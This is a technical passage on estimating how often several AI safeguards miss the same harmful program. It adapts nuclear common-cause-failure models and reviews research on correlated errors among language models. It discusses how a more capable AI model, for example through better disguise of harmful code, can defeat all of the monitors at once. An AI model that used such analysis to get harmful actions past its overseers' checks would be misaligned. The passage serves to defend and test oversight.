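The analyst can narrow this range by giving causes like the logging fault their own events with fixed probabilities, and using β only for causes that might grow with capability. Nobody has published measurements of whether β then rises when safeguards face increasingly capable models. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

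### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. Its measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on the two models' accuracy, and different wrong answers count as disagreement. The researchers sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. CAPA rose with accuracy in both collections and in each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects.

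The paper plots this trend but gives no slope that an analyst could apply to β. As a rough guide to scale, CAPA between similarly sized Falcon and Llama models was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the versions trained to follow instructions. The trend was steeper among instruction-trained models, possibly because developers use similar training data, so part of the apparent effect of capability may come from shared training.

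*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used a simpler measure, which was how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing among the wrong answers. For 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

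In the study's regressions, predicted agreement between two models from different companies on Helm rises from 52% when both are one standard deviation below average accuracy to 74% when both are one standard deviation above. On the Hugging Face questions, it rises only from 39% to 45%. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, more accurate models also had more correlated errors.

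CAPA is closer to β than the second study's measure is, though neither is a β. A safeguard can be wrong about a harmful program only by approving it, so two safeguards that both miss always agree, and the second study's measure would be 100% however rarely they missed together. When there are two possible verdicts with no probabilities attached, and the safeguards have equal miss rates, CAPA reduces to the ordinary correlation between misses, which is close to β when misses are rare. In the mixed record above, the correlation is 0.197 and β is 0.202.

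### How much difficulty explains

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its measure does not account for differences in question difficulty. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* checked for this and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. The closest thing to a replication, from 2026, casts doubt on that conclusion.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty. Once the analysis included difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

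In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, and the correlation between them almost vanished. The method had labelled any question that all the models got wrong as difficult, even when the mistake was peculiar to OpenAI's models. The correlation returned when the researchers added models from other developers. In the Hugging Face data, models also clustered more by developer and origin than by skill, which the researchers took as evidence of some real shared error.

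They also prove a theorem relevant to double counting. Any pattern of joint errors among m models can arise from models that err independently once some hidden property of the question is fixed, and that property never needs more than 2^m values. For three safeguards, eight kinds of demand are always enough. One kind, for example, could be demands that A and B always miss and C always catches. An analyst with a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can therefore reduce β to zero, whatever its true value. The analyst can guard against this by choosing the measure of difficulty before looking at the joint misses, then estimating β from the dependence that remains.

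Other recent results are mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to outliers. Once the question was fixed, the remaining errors of two team members were almost uncorrelated, which favours a model in which dependence comes from the demand. But Kohli found a specific shared bias among nine AI judges. On the items that all nine got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were false verdicts of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items had that label. Attributing these mistakes to difficulty would hide a fault that a developer might be able to correct.

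*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* adjusted for how tempting each wrong answer was to other models and still found more shared errors than expected by chance. The excess was about half as large for the pairs of models whose writing differed most in structure as for the most similar pairs. But the adjustment used each model's overall error rate, so clusters of hard questions could still explain some of the excess.

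*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a possible counterexample to the trend. The errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while weaker models shared patterns of error. The comparison used 62 questions, so the uncertainty range is about −0.13 to 0.36. It shows that models can be highly accurate without having strongly correlated errors, but it is too small to overturn the larger studies.

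### What this means for an upgraded safeguard

All these studies measured answers to questions, not safeguards missing harmful actions. They are relevant mainly to upgraded safeguards, which may miss less often but have a larger proportion of their misses in common.

Suppose an upgrade lowers the miss probability of each of the three safeguards against the capable model from 0.21 to 0.10. The probability of joint failure was 0.0278 before the upgrade. It falls as long as the new β is below about 0.27, so the developer would still benefit even if β more than doubled.

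*Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, offers a formula for this trade-off. Total error falls as e^(−bg) when capability g rises, while the shared fraction of errors grows from s_0 towards a limit s_max:

s(g) = s_max − (s_max − s_0)e^(−δg).

The shared error increases at first if δ(s_max − s_0) is greater than bs_0. With a starting fraction of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, that happens whenever δ is more than a quarter of b. Every upgraded safeguard would then miss less often, but a shared cause would defeat the whole group more often. The formula is an assumption motivated by the two studies of model errors, and nobody has fitted b or δ to safeguards. It is useful for checking how bad a rising β could be.

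### Models that include the shared condition

The beta factor is the simplest choice for the third step of the procedure. Several other models replace it with an explicit account of why safeguards miss together.

In the binomial failure rate model, hard demands can be treated as shocks. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* separates the frequency of shocks from the components' resistance to them. In its example, each of three components fails in a shock with probability 0.2, so 0.8% of shocks defeat all three. Capability can enter the model through this probability. If better disguise raises it to 0.4, then 6.4% of shocks defeat all three, even though hard demands are no more common than before. Estimating the frequency of shocks requires a record of the ones that caused no failure. Plant operators may never notice those, but AI testers write the demands and can label the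 hard ones in advance.

In a common-load model, every demand places a load on all the safeguards, and a safeguard misses if the load exceeds its own resistance on that demand. If load and resistance have bell-shaped distributions, two numbers describe a symmetric group of safeguards: the gap between average resistance and average load, and the fraction of the variation that comes from the load. A more capable AI model raises the average load.

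In this model, β changes with capability. Suppose the load accounts for 30% of the variation. When each safeguard misses 1% of demands, two of them miss together with probability 0.0006, equivalent to a β of about 0.05. When the load rises until each misses 21%, they miss together with probability 0.072, equivalent to a β of about 0.2. β roughly quadruples even though the load still accounts for 30% of the variation. An analyst who used the first β for the more capable AI model would therefore underestimate the probability that both safeguards miss.

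Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model gives each demand x its own miss probability θ(x), so three similar safeguards all miss with probability E[θ³]. Littlewood and Miller extended the idea to different kinds of safeguard, for which different demands may be hard:

Pr(A and B both miss) = Q_A Q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The Littlewood-Miller model is the better fit for a rule layer combined with a language model because it allows negative covariance. But for three different safeguards it requires three single, three pair and one triple miss probability, as many numbers as a complete description of their joint behaviour. The model saves effort only if the analyst can link difficulty to something measurable, such as the length of a program.

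Asking a language model to rate each item's difficulty does not seem to be enough. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), adjusting for such ratings removed at most 35% of the excess variation in errors, and less than 15% for four of six models. This was partly because the models rated almost every item as easy.

A Bayesian network represents each cause as a node connected to the components it can affect. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with three parameters for each cause: how often the condition occurs, how likely it is to spread from one component to another, and how likely a component is to fail when the condition is present. Suppose 5% of harmful programs use an unfamiliar programming language, and each of three safeguards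 misses 40% of those. All three check the same program, so the condition always spreads, and it causes all three to miss with probability 0.05 × 0.4³, or 0.0032. The safeguards can have different miss probabilities, and model capability can be a node that raises all of them.

Ma and colleagues judged the network impractical for the NRC's plant models. It would need new software, and failure records do not show how often a harmful condition was present without causing a failure. They preferred causal alpha factors, which keep the alpha-factor model but split its parameters by cause:

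α_k = the sum, over causes i, of γ_i × α_(k,i).

Here γ_i is the fraction of failure events that come from cause i, and α_(k,i) is the fraction of those events that involve exactly k components. Suppose 20% of failure events among three safeguards come from disguised code, with an α_3 of 0.3, and the rest have an α_3 of 0.05. The overall α_3 is then 0.10. If a new AI model raises the share from disguised code to 60%, the overall α_3 doubles to 0.20. The analyst can update the fractions after each release and test whether each cause's alphas have stayed the same.

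The drawback is sparse data. Wishart and colleagues report that about a quarter of the entries in the nuclear dataset have an error factor, which measures how far the upper end of the uncertainty range lies above its middle, of more than 20. They would treat such values as undetermined and use another method, such as expert elicitation. They also found that analysts had coded the cause of the same event differently in different records.

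Their review includes a close precedent for taking capability out of the ratios. Failures caused by extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a plant's water intake, have an α_2 of 0.219, about ten times the average for all causes. Wishart and colleagues recommend modelling these failures as consequences of the event that creates the stress, because they are not random equipment failures. A more capable AI model puts similar stress on safeguards, although that stress lasts until the next release.

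Bui and colleagues show how to combine an explicit model of one cause with a common-cause ratio for the rest. They simulated fatigue cracks in one coupling of a diesel generator and obtained an α_2 of 0.0023, then kept the industry value of 0.0138 for all other causes. Weighting each value by its share of the 52 recorded failures gave 0.0136, which is close to the industry value because the coupling accounted for only one failure. Capability would probably account for far more of a safeguard's misses, so modelling it separately should change the estimate more.

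| Model | Parameters for three safeguards at one capability level | Data that would fix them |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | 2 | Single and joint misses on the same demands |
| Binomial failure rate | 3, or 4 with shocks that always defeat every safeguard | Misses on demands labelled hard in advance, including demands that every safeguard caught |
| Common load | 2 | Single and pair misses, with triple misses as a check |
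| Eckhardt-Lee difficulty | 2 with a beta distribution, 3 without | Every safeguard's verdict on the same demands |
| Littlewood-Miller difficulty | 7 for three different kinds of safeguard | The same, with enough demands to see triple misses |
| Bayesian network | 3 for each cause, more if the safeguards differ | How often each condition occurs, with or without a miss |
| Causal alpha factors | 15 with five causes | Misses sorted by cause and by number of safeguards |

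For most developers, the beta factor within each level is a sensible start. For groups of three or more similar safeguards, the next step is the common-load and Eckhardt-Lee models, which need little extra data and allow for the possibility that a third safeguard catches what two others missed. The models with many parameters make sense only when the developer has hundreds of misses to sort.

### One unknown number or several

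One objection to this procedure is that its extra parameters give an analyst more room to reach a convenient answer. The ordinary beta-factor calculation needs only Q_t and β. The two-level version needs two miss probabilities, a β and the chance that the model is capable, plus a fifth number if β differs between levels.

A single β of 0.2 for the new model still contains the extra unknowns, because it combines a view about shared faults with a view about how capable the model will be. Stating the unknowns separately makes most of them testable. In 1,000 demands against the capable model, the expected number of joint misses is about 10 if shared failures stay at one in a thousand, 28 if β stays at 0.1, and 66 if β rises to 0.3, so a test of that size would usually distinguish the three cases. A couple of hundred demands would usually show whether the next release's miss probability is nearer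 11% or 21%.

The objection does hold for the 10% chance that the new model is capable, since a single release is not enough to tell whether that estimate was good. Raising it from 5% to 20% raises the average joint failure probability from 0.0023 to 0.0064. The analyst should therefore report the joint failure probability at each capability level alongside the average, so that readers who would estimate a different chance can reweight them.

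A single conservative β is still the better choice in some cases. If a regulator's limit on the joint miss probability is 0.15, a β of 0.5 with the capable model's miss probability gives 0.106, and further modelling would not change the decision. A single β also suits safeguards that are nearly copies of one another, and tests with too few misses to separate one cause from another. The conservative β has to be applied to the miss probability for the most capable model in the assessment. With the average miss probability of 0.03, even a β of 1 gives a joint miss probability of only 0.03. That is barely above the capable model's true figure in the example and well below the 0.066 that would follow if β rose to 0.3.

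### When to estimate again

Each new model needs at least a short test on a standard set of demands to show whether the old parameters still hold. The thresholds below are for 1,000 demands against a model that the developer believes is ordinary. Results would cross each threshold by chance alone less than 2% of the time.

| Sign | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|
| One safeguard misses 18 or more demands, when the prediction is 10 | Its miss probability, and the model's capability level |
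| All three safeguards miss four or more demands, when the prediction is one | β, after checking the single miss probabilities |
| The safeguards' miss probabilities move apart | The common-cause group |
| The safeguards start to miss demands that used to be easy | The measure of difficulty |
| Investigators cannot match new misses to any listed cause | The list of explicit causes, and β |

Analysts should make new estimates, without waiting for test results, when a safeguard moves to a new base model, especially the one that the AI model it checks is built on. They should do the same when the AI model gets new tools or more computing time, when alarm thresholds change, or when users start sending different kinds of demands.

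A change in β can easily go undetected in a short test. If β doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 for the ordinary model, the expected number of joint misses in 1,000 demands would rise from one to two, and the count would reach the threshold of four about 14% of the time. The developer can make a change easier to detect by adding a fixed set of harder demands, on which the safeguards miss more often, and running the same set against every release.
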